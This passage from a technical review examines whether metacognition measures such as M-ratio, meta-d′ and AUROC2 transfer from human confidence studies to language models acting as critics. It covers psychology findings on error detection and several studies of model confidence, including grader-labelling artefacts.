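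That version is more useful when confidence draws on information that the decision didn't use. Dayan simulated a judge with a d′ of 1 whose confidence drew on a noisy copy of the original evidence and on separate evidence about the truth. A critic that runs code after giving its verdict would be similar. With weak separate evidence, the M-ratio was 1.7 and the confidence removed 12% of the uncertainty. With strong separate evidence, the M-ratio rose to 4.5 and the share removed to 70%. An M-ratio of 4.5 is hard to interpret because the d′ of the original decision is no longer a sensible limit, but the 70% is still the share of uncertainty removed.

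Cacioli used the share of uncertainty removed to compare four small open models on trivia questions, taking the average log-probability of each answer's tokens as the model's confidence. Small samples make metacognitive information look larger than it is, so Cacioli shuffled the confidence scores, measured how much information appeared by chance, and subtracted it. The shares ranged from 15% for Gemma-2 to 30% for the base version of Llama-3, which was the least accurate of the four. The larger a model's share, the more accuracy it gained when it withheld its least confident answers.

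This is some evidence that metacognitive information tracks something users need, but it doesn't favour efficiency over ranking. AUROC2 puts the four models in the same order, and Cacioli notes that correcting for the base rate made almost no difference because the models' accuracies were fairly close. With only four models, two unrelated orderings would match one time in 24.

Cacioli's earlier versions ranked Mistral first, but their automatic grader missed many correct answers that came inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's correct answers. With a better grader, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and its share of uncertainty removed fell from 33% to 21%, which put it third. The models' answers and confidence scores had not changed. Calibration, AUROC2 and meta-d′ also depend on labels of which answers are right, so marking a model's right answers wrong will make well-placed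 confidence look like a failure to notice errors.

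## Does the efficiency ratio work on language models?

Psychologists designed M-ratio for people who press one of two buttons and then rate their confidence. For years, most researchers assumed without thorough checks that it corrected for skill as intended. It does so fairly well for people, but its limits matter a lot for language models.

### How the ratio performs on people

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on six existing datasets. In each, people made two-choice judgements about what they saw, such as whether a grid held more X's or O's. Five of the measures, including AUROC2 and meta-d′, do not correct for skill. Ten more are corrected versions of those five, which either divide the measure by the value that signal detection theory predicts for the person or subtract that value from it. The remaining two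 come from explicit models of how noise gets into confidence ratings.

All 17 measures respond when confidence ratings are made less accurate. When Rahnev moved the ratings on 2% of the trials in one dataset by one point in the wrong direction, average meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98. At 6%, it fell to 0.72. The measures differ in what else affects them. The table gives some of Rahnev's effect sizes, which are differences between two conditions in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

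| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher ratings overall |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC2 | +2.29 | +0.51 |
| Meta-d′ | +2.47 | +0.44 |
| M-ratio (meta-d′ / d′) | −0.18 | +0.27 |
| Meta-d′ − d′ | −0.58 | +0.43 |
| AUROC2 / expected AUROC2 | −0.39 | +0.09 |

An easier task greatly raises AUROC2 and meta-d′ but hardly affects M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. Subtracting d′ instead of dividing by it is a much worse way to correct for task difficulty. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) explains why, using the example of a person who picks confidence ratings at random. That person's meta-d′ is zero on any task, so the ratio stays at zero, but the difference is −1 when d′ is 1 and −3 when d′ is 3.

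The small negative effect of d′ on M-ratio seems to be real. Guggenmos analysed a public collection of confidence experiments with nearly 7,000 participants and found that M-ratio fell by about 0.08 for each extra unit of d′. In simulated judges with noisy ratings, M-ratio showed the same slow decline at high d′, but it also dropped steeply towards zero as d′ approached zero. A difference of 0.05 in M-ratio between two judges of unequal skill therefore means little.

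Low skill also makes the ratio unstable, because it brings the denominator close to zero. In Guggenmos's simulations, the M-ratios of judges who were right 60% of the time and completed 250 trials correlated at only 0.2 from one session to the next. The correlation was about 0.8 for judges who were right 80% of the time and completed 400 to 600 trials. Even among real participants with at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5, the M-ratio was negative for 2.4% and above 1.5 for 4%.

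Rahnev found that with 100 trials per person, scores from odd and even trials correlated at 0.84 or better for every measure. But M-ratios from different days correlated at only 0.42, even with 400 trials a day, compared with 0.84 for d′. The day-to-day figures come from one dataset, though a smaller study had found similar results. A language model's weights don't change from day to day, but its questions and prompts do, so an M-ratio from one set of questions may not predict the M-ratio from another.

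For critics, the biggest gap in the evidence concerns response bias, because a critic may be far stricter or more lenient than most people in laboratory experiments. Rahnev had one suitable dataset, in which ten people judged images under changing rewards and odds. Their criteria shifted a lot, but none of the 17 measures changed significantly. This is reassuring, but a sample of ten is too small to rule out a moderate effect, and Rahnev treats the result as preliminary.

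Rahnev still recommends M-ratio as the default because it is the best established measure and none of the others clearly did better, though three did about as well. Rahnev advises researchers who use it to aim for a d′ above 1, collect at least 100 trials, and use questions of a single difficulty where they can. Mixing easy and hard questions inflates the score, because a judge can then look perceptive by being confident on the easy ones. Rahnev also warns against reading every M-ratio below 1 as a loss of evidence between the decision and the rating, since mixed difficulty and other factors can also change the ratio.

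### Three models on two-choice tasks

Thousands of trials are much easier to get from a language model than from a person. Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, none of which is current, on three two-choice tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative (the sentiment task), whether it came from speech or writing (the source task), and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it (the missing-word task). They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in each reply. They judged 20,000 sentences in the sentiment task and 10,000 in each of the others, with each sentence in a fresh conversation.

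| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Source | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Source | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Source | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
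| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every M-ratio is below 1, so by this measure all three models had better evidence than their ratings conveyed. M-ratio was designed not to depend on how well a model does the task, and the results largely fit that aim. DeepSeek's d′ on the sentiment task is more than twice its d′ on the missing-word task, yet its M-ratio is almost the same on both, while its AUROC2 falls from 0.80 on sentiment to 0.57 on missing words. Across the nine rows, the rank correlation with d′ is 0.9 for AUROC2 and 0.45 for M-ratio. With only nine rows, the M-ratio correlation is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

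Mistral is the exception. Its M-ratio varies from 0.69 to 0.90 and is highest where its d′ is highest. Guggenmos found that M-ratio tends to fall slightly as people's skill rises, so that bias can't explain Mistral's pattern. Mistral may really use more of its evidence when it judges sentiment. If so, an M-ratio measured on one task doesn't describe the model in general, and a critic's efficiency at checking proofs would be weak evidence of its efficiency at checking code.

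Servajean and Servajean also looked for a case in which the two measures give opposite answers. DeepSeek on the sentiment task has a higher AUROC2 than Mistral on the source task (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Anyone who read AUROC2 as a measure of self-knowledge would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek used its evidence better. But this reversal required comparing different models on different tasks. When the models did the same task, both measures ranked them in the same order, except for GPT-5 and Mistral on sentiment, whose M-ratios were too close to separate. So the correction mattered most for comparisons across tasks, and much less for choosing a model for a given task.

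Skill can't be the only reason AUROC2 varied so much. On the missing-word task, Mistral's meta-d′ was 0.86. An ideal unbiased observer with a d′ of 0.86 and a fine-grained scale would have an AUROC2 of about 0.64, but Mistral's was 0.55. The models used the full range of ratings only in the sentiment task, and elsewhere Mistral used little more than two of the five points. That produces many ties, which pull AUROC2 towards 0.5. The sentiment task was also the easiest for all three models, so the correlation of 0.9 probably reflects both skill and the coarseness of the ratings. Meta-d′ is less sensitive to where a model puts its confidence thresholds, which helps someone studying the model, but a user who has to act on the ratings still can't use them to tell tied answers apart.

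The M-ratios may be somewhat too high, because ordinary sentences vary in difficulty and Rahnev says that mixing difficulties inflates the score. GPT-5's M-ratio of 0.87 therefore doesn't show that only 13% of the evidence was lost.

In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two responses carried a high risk, and checked whether the criterion moved. GPT-5's criterion on the source task went from −1.21 to 1.00 depending on which response was risky, while DeepSeek's on the sentiment task moved only from 0.14 to 0.31. If sensitivity and criterion are separate, d′ should not change. It showed no significant change in 19 of 27 comparisons, but in four it clearly changed, by between 13% and 41%, and three of those four were GPT-5's. These changes may have occurred because the two evidence curves have unequal widths, or because a warning about risk changes how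 carefully a reasoning model reads the sentence.

### Why open-ended questions break the ratio

Most questions people ask language models don't have just two possible answers. In the first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli tried to apply M-ratio to trivia questions anyway. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 8,000 questions at each of seven temperatures (the temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words), producing 224,000 answers.

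A model that answers "Canberra" hasn't chosen between two responses, so there are no hits and false alarms from which to compute d′. Cacioli built a substitute by sorting each model's answers by average log-probability and dividing them into eight equal groups. He treated answers in the top four groups as if the model had judged them correct, and those in the bottom four as if it had judged them incorrect. The distance from the middle served as the confidence rating.

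Mistral had the highest d′ of the four models, 1.60, and ranked first on AUROC2, but it had the lowest M-ratio, 0.85. The other three had M-ratios of 0.98, 1.05 and 1.05. Cacioli concluded that Mistral had the most knowledge but the worst self-monitoring.

This d′ and this meta-d′ measure the same thing. In the sentiment task, a model's verdict and its confidence rating are separate outputs, so a model that judged sentiment very well but rated its confidence at random could have a d′ of 3 and a meta-d′ of 0. That can't happen in Cacioli's setup, because the log-probability supplies both the "decision" and the "confidence".

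Suppose the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, one standard deviation apart. Splitting the answers at the midpoint between the curves gives a d′ of 1, and so does splitting them anywhere else. The fitted meta-d′ is therefore also 1, and the M-ratio (meta-d′/d′) is 1/1. If the curves are three standard deviations apart, the ratio is 3/3, and if they are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, so that confidence is almost worthless, it is 0.1/0.1. M-ratio comes out near 1 in every case, so it can't show whether a model's log-probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones well or barely at all.

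The ratio moves away from 1 because of sampling noise or the shape of the curves. If the curves have different widths, the fit no longer matches the cut at the middle. In Cacioli's first analysis, Mistral had the most unequal widths of any model, which probably explains its low M-ratio better than poor self-monitoring does.

In later versions, Cacioli accepts this objection, treating M-ratio as undefined for open-ended answers and replacing it with the share of uncertainty that confidence removes. Servajean and Servajean say researchers can still label any response "correct" or "incorrect" and run the calculation, but warn that its assumptions may then fail. The objection does not apply to a critic's accept-or-reject verdicts.

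### What a biased grader did to the replacement

Using the new measure, Cacioli reported in the second version of the paper that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was. This pattern was also mostly an artefact, because the faulty automatic grader had underrated the wordiest model's accuracy. With corrected labels, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness was −0.80 on one set of questions and 0.00 on the other, and Cacioli withdrew the claim.

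The study that supplied the data for three of the four models had already reported a problem with the grader. Cacioli had people check 1,200 of its judgements, and they found that it missed 30.1% of correct answers. He argued that this wouldn't affect the order of the results, because a model gives the same wordy answers at every temperature. That is a fair argument for comparing one model at two temperatures, but it fails for comparing two models when one is wordier.

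Correcting the grader's mistakes lowered Mistral's share of uncertainty removed. If the mistakes had been random, they would have blurred the link between confidence and correctness, and correcting them would have raised the share. Part of the original share must therefore have come from log-probabilities predicting which answers the grader would accept rather than which were correct, perhaps because short answers and full sentences tend to have different average log-probabilities.

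The new labels also contain errors. People checked a further 630 responses from seven models and found that 18.4% of the answers the improved grader still rejected were correct. This rate was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others, so the current ranking of the four models could change again.

Some of Cacioli's findings held after the relabelling, though not always in their original form. The evidence curves still have unequal widths, but the ratio of the widths now ranges from 0.78 in one model to 1.18 in another, so the curve for correct answers is no longer always the wider one. Anyone who computes d′ for a language model should check the widths for that model.

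The models' confidence was least informative on science and technology questions. Correcting the labels made this result more uniform, and science is now the weakest of six subject areas for all four models. Confidence removed 8% of the uncertainty about Gemma-2's science answers, compared with 28% for its answers about popular culture. Some of the margins are tiny, though, and Gemma-2's confidence was almost as uninformative on geography. The four results also aren't independent, because all the models answered the same questions under the same grader.

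The link between informative confidence and gains from abstention also held for language models. When Cacioli kept only the half of the answers with the highest log-probability, the base Llama-3's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0%, a gain of 26 points. Gemma-2's rose from 62.7% to 80.1%, a gain of 17. The instruction-tuned Llama-3 was less accurate than Gemma-2 on the full set (58.4%) but more accurate on the retained half (82.8%). Some of this link is built into the measures, because a model's gain and its informativeness score both depend on how well the same log-probabilities separate the same right and wrong answers. AUROC2 would have predicted the gains just as well.

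### Other studies with the same fault

*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) used the original arrangement of eight groups and has the same problem. Quantisation means storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Cacioli ran the instruction-tuned Llama-3 on the same 3,000 trivia questions with roughly 5-bit weights and with 16-bit weights, and computed M-ratio for four subject areas. In arts and literature, M-ratio went from 0.61, the lowest of the four, to 1.54, the highest. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two sets of M-ratios, though the published values give −0.20. The four areas ranked in the same order by AUROC2 both times. He concluded that quantisation had changed d′ unevenly across subjects and that this had caused the changes in M-ratio.

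A simpler explanation is that d′ and meta-d′ were two noisy estimates of one quantity. In arts and literature, d′ was 0.89 and meta-d′ was 0.54 with the 5-bit weights. With the 16-bit weights, they were 0.56 and 0.86. The two nearly swapped values, while their average stayed at about 0.71. Every d′ in this comparison was also below 1, and Rahnev advises against relying on ratios when d′ is that low.

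M-ratio varied just as much when the format stayed the same and the questions changed. On an earlier set of trivia questions with the 5-bit weights, science had the lowest M-ratio of the four areas, 0.79. On the new set, with the same weights, it had the highest, 1.35. Cacioli had chosen science as the subject for extra training because of the earlier low figure, and the training did not improve meta-d′.

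In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and state their confidence as a number. The questions were multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common misconceptions, plus school mathematics problems for which the model had to supply a number. The M-ratios ran from 0.62 for the smaller of two Qwen3 models to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. These numbers aren't comparable with Servajean and Servajean's, although the ranges are similar. The paper defines d′ using the shares of right and wrong answers whose confidence exceeds one threshold, and meta-d′ using the same two shares at another threshold, so both measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its formula for meta-d′ is also the "type 2 d′" that Barrett, Dienes and Seth had found unsound.

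The published figures suggest that this correction for skill did almost nothing. Dividing each model's meta-d′ by its M-ratio gives a d′ between 1.92 and 2.01 for all six models, although their accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%. M-ratio was therefore about half of meta-d′, and it ranked the models in the same order as AUROC.

This weakens the paper's main recommendation, which is to ask for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100. Every model had its highest M-ratio on the 0–20 scale, but the gains were small (0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2), and the fixed thresholds fall in different places on the two scales. "Above 0.9" means 91 or more on the 0–100 scale and 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale. Calibration also improved. GPT-5.2's expected calibration error on one test fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with ten equal-width bins, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with ten bins holding equal numbers of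 answers, so most of the improvement came from how the bins divided the answers.

Dai and Wang's findings about the replies themselves don't depend on any of this. On the 0–100 scale, each model's three most common ratings, mostly round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, made up 78% to 92% of its replies. No model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the ratings clustered closer to the top instead of spreading across the range. On a scale from 3 to 38, as many as 21% of one model's ratings fell well outside the permitted range.

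Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence rating of 100 to 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. Suppose a critic rated its verdicts the same way, and a company had time to recheck the 500 least confident verdicts in every 1,000. It could recheck the 316 with lower ratings, but would have to pick the other 184 at random from the 684 rated 100. Of those 684, about 144 would be wrong.

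## What studies of people show about noticing errors

When Gemini gave a confidence rating of 100 to a wrong answer, it may have had no evidence of the mistake, or it may have had evidence that the rating didn't reflect. Psychologists have long asked a similar question about people, which is whether noticing one's own errors is a separate ability or comes with being good at the task. Nearly all their experiments use type 2 tasks, in which people rate their own decisions, so the results apply most directly to a critic's confidence in its verdicts.

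### Equal skill, unequal insight

One way to separate skill from insight is to hold skill constant and see whether insight still varies. In *Relating Introspective Accuracy to Individual Differences in Brain Structure*, Fleming, Weil and colleagues (2010) showed 32 people two brief displays of striped patches and asked which display contained a patch with higher contrast. People then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A computer kept adjusting the contrast so that everyone was right 70% to 74% of the time. AUROC2 still ranged from 0.55, which is close to guessing, to 0.75. Scores from the two halves of each person's data correlated at 0.69, so these differences were fairly stable.

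An ideal observer who was right 71% of the time would have an AUROC2 of about 0.67. The people at the bottom of the range therefore failed to use most of their evidence, while those at the top did better than the evidence behind their decisions should allow. The changing contrast may explain part of the high scores, because mixing easier and harder trials inflates them. People may also score higher because they learn something after they decide.

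AUROC2 did not correlate significantly with accuracy (r = −0.21). This is weak evidence that insight is independent of skill, because the design kept accuracy nearly equal across participants. The experiment shows that people with the same skill can differ in insight, but it can't show how insight changes as skill grows.

People with higher AUROC2 also had more gray matter in the right anterior prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, but the amount didn't correlate with d′. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, describe better evidence that this region matters. Patients with damage to it had lower AUROC2 on a visual task, although they did the task as well as other people. Similarly, people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, can tell visual stimuli apart well above chance but have little idea which of their responses are right.

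### Does insight carry over between tasks?

If noticing errors is a general ability, people who are good at it in one task should be good at it in others. This seems to hold within vision. In *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011) found that people's insight into their own performance correlated strongly across two visual tasks, though skill at one task did not predict skill at the other. Most studies that compared vision with memory found no significant correlation in insight.

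Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, suspected that those studies, with 23 to 52 people each, were too small. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study of 40 people has slightly less than a 50% chance of finding it significant, even with perfect measurements. Some studies had also used AUROC2, which mixes insight with skill, and some had compared a two-choice task in one domain with a yes/no task in the other. People's confidence tends to be less informative when they answer "no" than when they answer "yes", so comparing different types of task could hide a shared ability.

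Mazancieux and colleagues therefore gave 181 people four two-choice tasks. They had to remember pairs of words, answer general knowledge questions, judge which of two circles held more dots, and add up the numbers in a string like 7A5N2 while remembering the letters. People rated their confidence after each answer. The researchers then estimated how M-ratios correlated across tasks using a hierarchical model, which fits everyone's data together and allows for the uncertainty in each person's score. They also computed an M-ratio for each person on each task and correlated the results.

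| Pair of tasks | Hierarchical model | Simple correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs and dots | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Word pairs and general knowledge | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Word pairs and letter-number strings | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Dots and general knowledge | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Dots and letter-number strings | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| General knowledge and letter-number strings | 0.41 | 0.12 |

In the hierarchical model, the 95% intervals excluded zero for five of the six correlations, all but the one between word pairs and dots. Only two of the simple correlations were significant after correction for multiple tests. Each task had just 40 trials, far below the 100 that Rahnev recommends, and the average d′ on the dots task was 0.92, low enough to make individual ratios unstable. This noise pulls simple correlations towards zero, so the hierarchical estimates are probably closer to the truth. But the highest correlation,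 0.69, has a wide interval, from 0.36 to 0.94. The analysis that the researchers registered in advance used AUROC2 instead. In their simulations, the hierarchical model recovered correlations of this size from 40 trials better than the simple method did. This shows that the model works when the correlations exist, but it is weaker evidence that they exist in people.

Later results are mixed. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* reports a correlation of 0.37 between a memory task and a learning task. A larger study of 473 people, *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, reports a correlation of only 0.09 for M-ratio across tasks from different domains, compared with 0.52 for people's general level of confidence. Some of that gap is probably because M-ratio is harder to measure. Still, people's tendency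 to give high ratings seems to carry over between tasks much more reliably than their ability to rate errors lower than correct answers.

### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on a test overestimated themselves most. On a logical reasoning test, the bottom quarter of participants ranked on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 68th. The best performers slightly underestimated their rank. Kruger and Dunning argued that unskilled people both make mistakes and fail to notice them, because recognizing a wrong answer takes the same knowledge as answering correctly.

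Critics of this explanation point out that the pattern can arise without any difference in insight. One cause is regression to the mean. Suppose someone who normally ranks at the 20th percentile has an unlucky day and ranks at the 10th. If their estimate of their own rank stays the same, the bad luck adds ten points to their apparent overestimate. Good luck has the opposite effect at the top. Researchers can remove this artefact by using one set of questions to sort people by skill and another to measure how far off their estimates are.

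A second explanation still holds after that correction. People are poor at guessing their rank and tend to think they are better than average. If everyone guessed the 65th percentile, someone at the 12th would overestimate by 53 points and someone at the 88th would underestimate by 23. This is roughly the pattern Kruger and Dunning found, even though nobody in the example has any insight into their own rank.

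Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, turned the second explanation and the double burden into competing mathematical models. In both, people start with a belief about their ability and update it according to how well they think they did on each question. They misjudge whether an answer was right with probability ε, so

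P(thinks answer is right) = (1 − ε) × P(right) + ε × P(wrong)

In the simpler model, ε is the same for everyone, and poor performers overestimate themselves only because their prior belief pulls their estimates towards the middle. In the other model, ε falls as a person's score rises. The two models differ mainly in their predictions for very low and very high scorers, who are rare, so the researchers needed large samples. They repeated two of Kruger and Dunning's tests online. 3,515 people answered 20 grammar questions and 3,543 answered 20 logic questions, then estimated how many they had got right.

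The model with a changing ε fitted better in both cases. For grammar, its best-fitting ε falls from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with all of them right. For logic, it falls from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.35. With samples this large the statistical preference is clear, but letting ε change reduced the squared error of the predictions by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. Jansen and colleagues never asked people about individual answers. They inferred ε from the estimated totals, and they note that changing how strongly people hold their prior beliefs has similar effects on the curve.

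McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, asked participants about individual answers. The 151 participants, all current or former university students, chose which of two shapes completed a grid. The researchers used 48 of these puzzles to measure skill and another 90, each followed by a confidence rating, for all other measures. Meta-d′ closely tracked performance, but M-ratio was unrelated to it. Poor performers were also less confident than good ones. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that differences in metacognition did not cause the Dunning–Kruger pattern, which they consider a statistical artefact.

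The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Jansen and colleagues' ε measures how often people misjudge their answers, without correcting for how much evidence they had. Like meta-d′, it should improve with skill even if everyone uses their evidence equally well. Both studies are therefore consistent with the idea that less skilled people miss more of their own errors because they have less evidence. It is still disputed whether those missed errors explain why less skilled people overestimate their scores. McIntosh and colleagues' result is more useful for judging whether insight is a separate ability, because it compares insight with the evidence available, but it comes from a single kind of puzzle and a fairly narrow group of people.

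### Evidence that arrives after the decision

People often know they have made a mistake as soon as they make it. From the 1960s onwards, the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt studied this with simple tasks that people had to do quickly. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) recounts that people detected and corrected their errors very reliably without feedback. They were less reliable when the stimulus appeared only briefly, or when the next one followed soon after their response, which suggests that they were still processing the stimulus after responding. Rabbitt compared the process to a committee that acts on the first few votes and discovers its mistake as the rest come in.

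In drift-diffusion models of decision-making, the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a fixed boundary, and then acts. The total at that point is the same for right and wrong decisions, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Evidence that accumulates afterwards usually supports a right decision and contradicts a wrong one. In the simulations in *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior*, meta-d′ was close to zero when confidence was based on the evidence at the moment of decision, and it rose when evidence accumulated for longer afterwards.

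Yeung and Summerfield also describe an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues in which this happened. People watched moving dots and pushed a handle towards a target on the left or right. The dots vanished when their hand began to move, yet people sometimes changed direction on the way, more often from the wrong target to the correct one than the reverse. They were evidently using information they had already seen but not finished processing.

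Evidence that arrives after the verdict can also push M-ratio above 1. Suppose a critic has a d′ of 2 and an unbiased criterion, so it rejects an answer when its suspicion score is above the midpoint. After giving its verdict, it gets a second, independent score of the same quality. It reports high confidence if the two scores together still support the verdict, and low confidence otherwise. It will then be confident in 97% of its right verdicts and 33% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer with only the first score would have to be confident in 85% of its wrong verdicts to be confident in 97% of its right ones.

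The observer would need a d′ of about 4.1 to match the critic's ratings with a single score, so the critic's M-ratio is about 2.1. This ratio exaggerates the value of the second score, since the two scores together have a d′ of only 2.8. The fitting method assumes that the verdict and the rating come from the same evidence. Under that assumption, only a very high d′ could produce so many errors rated doubtful and so few correct verdicts rated doubtful.

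M-ratio can exceed 1 in people. In *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency*, it averaged 1.08 on a visual task and 0.73 on a memory task. Mazancieux and colleagues instead found higher values for memory than for vision, so neither study supports a general claim that people have better insight into one than the other.

### First-order and second-order models

Fleming and Daw distinguish three accounts of where confidence comes from. In a first-order model, the decision and the confidence rating use the same evidence. An unbiased judge of this kind can't notice its own errors, because if the evidence had suggested that its decision was probably wrong, it would have made the other decision. Its confidence therefore can't fall below 50%. A postdecisional model adds evidence that arrives after the decision, so confidence can fall below 50%.

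In a second-order model, the decision and the rating draw on two separate but correlated pieces of evidence. The person rating the decision has to work out how likely it is to be right, much as they would for someone else's decision. If d is the true state of the world, a is the action taken and x is the evidence available to the rater, the rule is

P(d | x, a) ∝ P(d | x) × P(a | x, d)

The second factor makes the action itself evidence, so a rater whose own evidence is neutral should still have some confidence in a decision-maker who is usually right.

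Suppose the decision-maker and the rater would each be right 84% of the time on their own, and the rater knows this. The share of errors that the rater notices then depends on how strongly the noise in their evidence is correlated:

| Correlation | Errors noticed | Right decisions wrongly called errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 3% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The rater is equally skilled in all three cases, but when the correlation is 1, whatever misled the decision-maker also misleads the rater, and the second-order model becomes a first-order one.

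Not all theories make this prediction. Fleming and Daw contrast their model with one from memory research, in which a person draws one sample of evidence to answer and another to rate the answer, then compares the second sample with fixed thresholds. In that model, a higher correlation between the two samples improves the ratings, because they reflect the decision more closely. Experiments that varied the correlation could decide between the two models.

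Some evidence suggests that people use their own actions as information. In an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, participants judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better if they rated it after deciding, rather than between seeing the word and deciding. Fleming and Daw had simulated this effect with their model before they learned of the data. The model also predicts lower confidence after a decision, and the difference was in that direction but wasn't significant. Extra time to think could also have improved the ratings, so the experiment doesn't rule out a postdecisional model.

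### Judging one's own work as someone else's

If rating one's own decision is like rating another person's, people might notice more of their own errors when they believe the work is someone else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Participants answered five logic problems, each with five options, and wrote an argument for each answer. They then saw the problems again with answers and arguments presented as other people's. For one problem, the answer and argument were their own, and the screen showed a different answer as the one they had originally given.

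About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the switch (53% in one experiment and 46% in another), and the researchers excluded them. Of the rest, 56% and 58% rejected their own argument. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often (66% and 69%) than their arguments for right ones (41% and 43%).

In the second experiment, participants first gave a quick answer and then had a chance to change it while writing their argument. This allows a comparison with how the same people treated their answers when they knew they were their own. Counting each abandoned wrong answer as a hit gives the following results:

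| | While justifying their own answer | When it seemed to be someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers abandoned | 20% | 69% |
| Right answers abandoned | 24% | 43% |
| d′ | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| c | 0.8 | −0.2 |

People became more willing to reject arguments and better at telling wrong ones from right ones. But the trick did more than make their argument look like someone else's. Participants were also shown an alternative answer as their own, and when their real answer was wrong, the alternative was always correct. Some may have recognised the right answer once they saw it singled out, without finding any flaw in their argument. Trouche and colleagues themselves think the important factor is whether people disagree with an argument's conclusion, regardless of who wrote it.

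Excluding the people who noticed the switch may also have affected the results. In the second experiment, 61% of people with right answers noticed it, compared with 30% of people with wrong answers. The people with right answers who remained may have been less sure of their answers, and so more willing to give them up.

### Which findings could carry over to critics

Researchers can test predictions from several of these results on language models. If McIntosh and colleagues' finding holds for critics, AUROC2 should rise as critics get better at judging answers, while M-ratio stays roughly level. The second-order model predicts that if two critics can solve a set of problems equally well, the one whose mistakes overlap less with the generator's will catch more of the generator's errors. It also predicts that confidence ratings will be better when given after a verdict than before one, provided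 that a rating given before would miss some of the evidence behind the verdict.

Giving a critic more time to check an answer after its verdict should raise its M-ratio, possibly above 1, but only if the critic finds something new. Trouche and colleagues' experiment is easy to improve with a language model because the model can judge the same answer in separate conversations. Researchers can change the stated author without also supplying an alternative answer, and they don't have to exclude participants who remember what they wrote.

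Other findings depend on how human brains and bodies work. People catch their slips partly because the brain is still processing what they saw when the hand moves. A language model has the whole answer before it gives a verdict, and it gets no further evidence unless it generates more text or uses a tool. Language models also have no known counterpart to the anterior prefrontal cortex, so the studies of patients can't show whether a critic's insight is separable from its skill. The correlations across tasks are hard to apply to models because they describe differences among people who learned and took the tests separately. Language models often share training data and methods, and a dozen of them would give a much less precise estimate than Mazancieux and colleagues got from 181 people.

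## Do language models recognise their own wrong answers?

Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether language models recognise their own wrong answers. That year, a team at the AI company Anthropic reported that models could estimate fairly well which of their own answers were right, and that larger models did it better. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind found that models usually had fewer right answers after reviewing their own reasoning. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model may lose right answers in a review either because it can't tell them from wrong ones or because it can do so fairly well but still changes too many of them.

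### P(True) and P(IK)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it the question again, with its answer labelled as a proposed answer, and asked whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A), so 1 − P(True) is a suspicion score like any other critic's. The models had no way to distinguish text they had written from text someone gave them, so they were in effect judging an answer by an unnamed author.

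P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability a model gives, before it sees any answer, that it will answer a question correctly. For each training question, Kadavath and colleagues collected 30 answers from the model and trained it to predict the share that were right. P(IK) alone can't identify a wrong answer. If a model gets a question right in 15 of 30 tries, the right and wrong answers all have the same P(IK).

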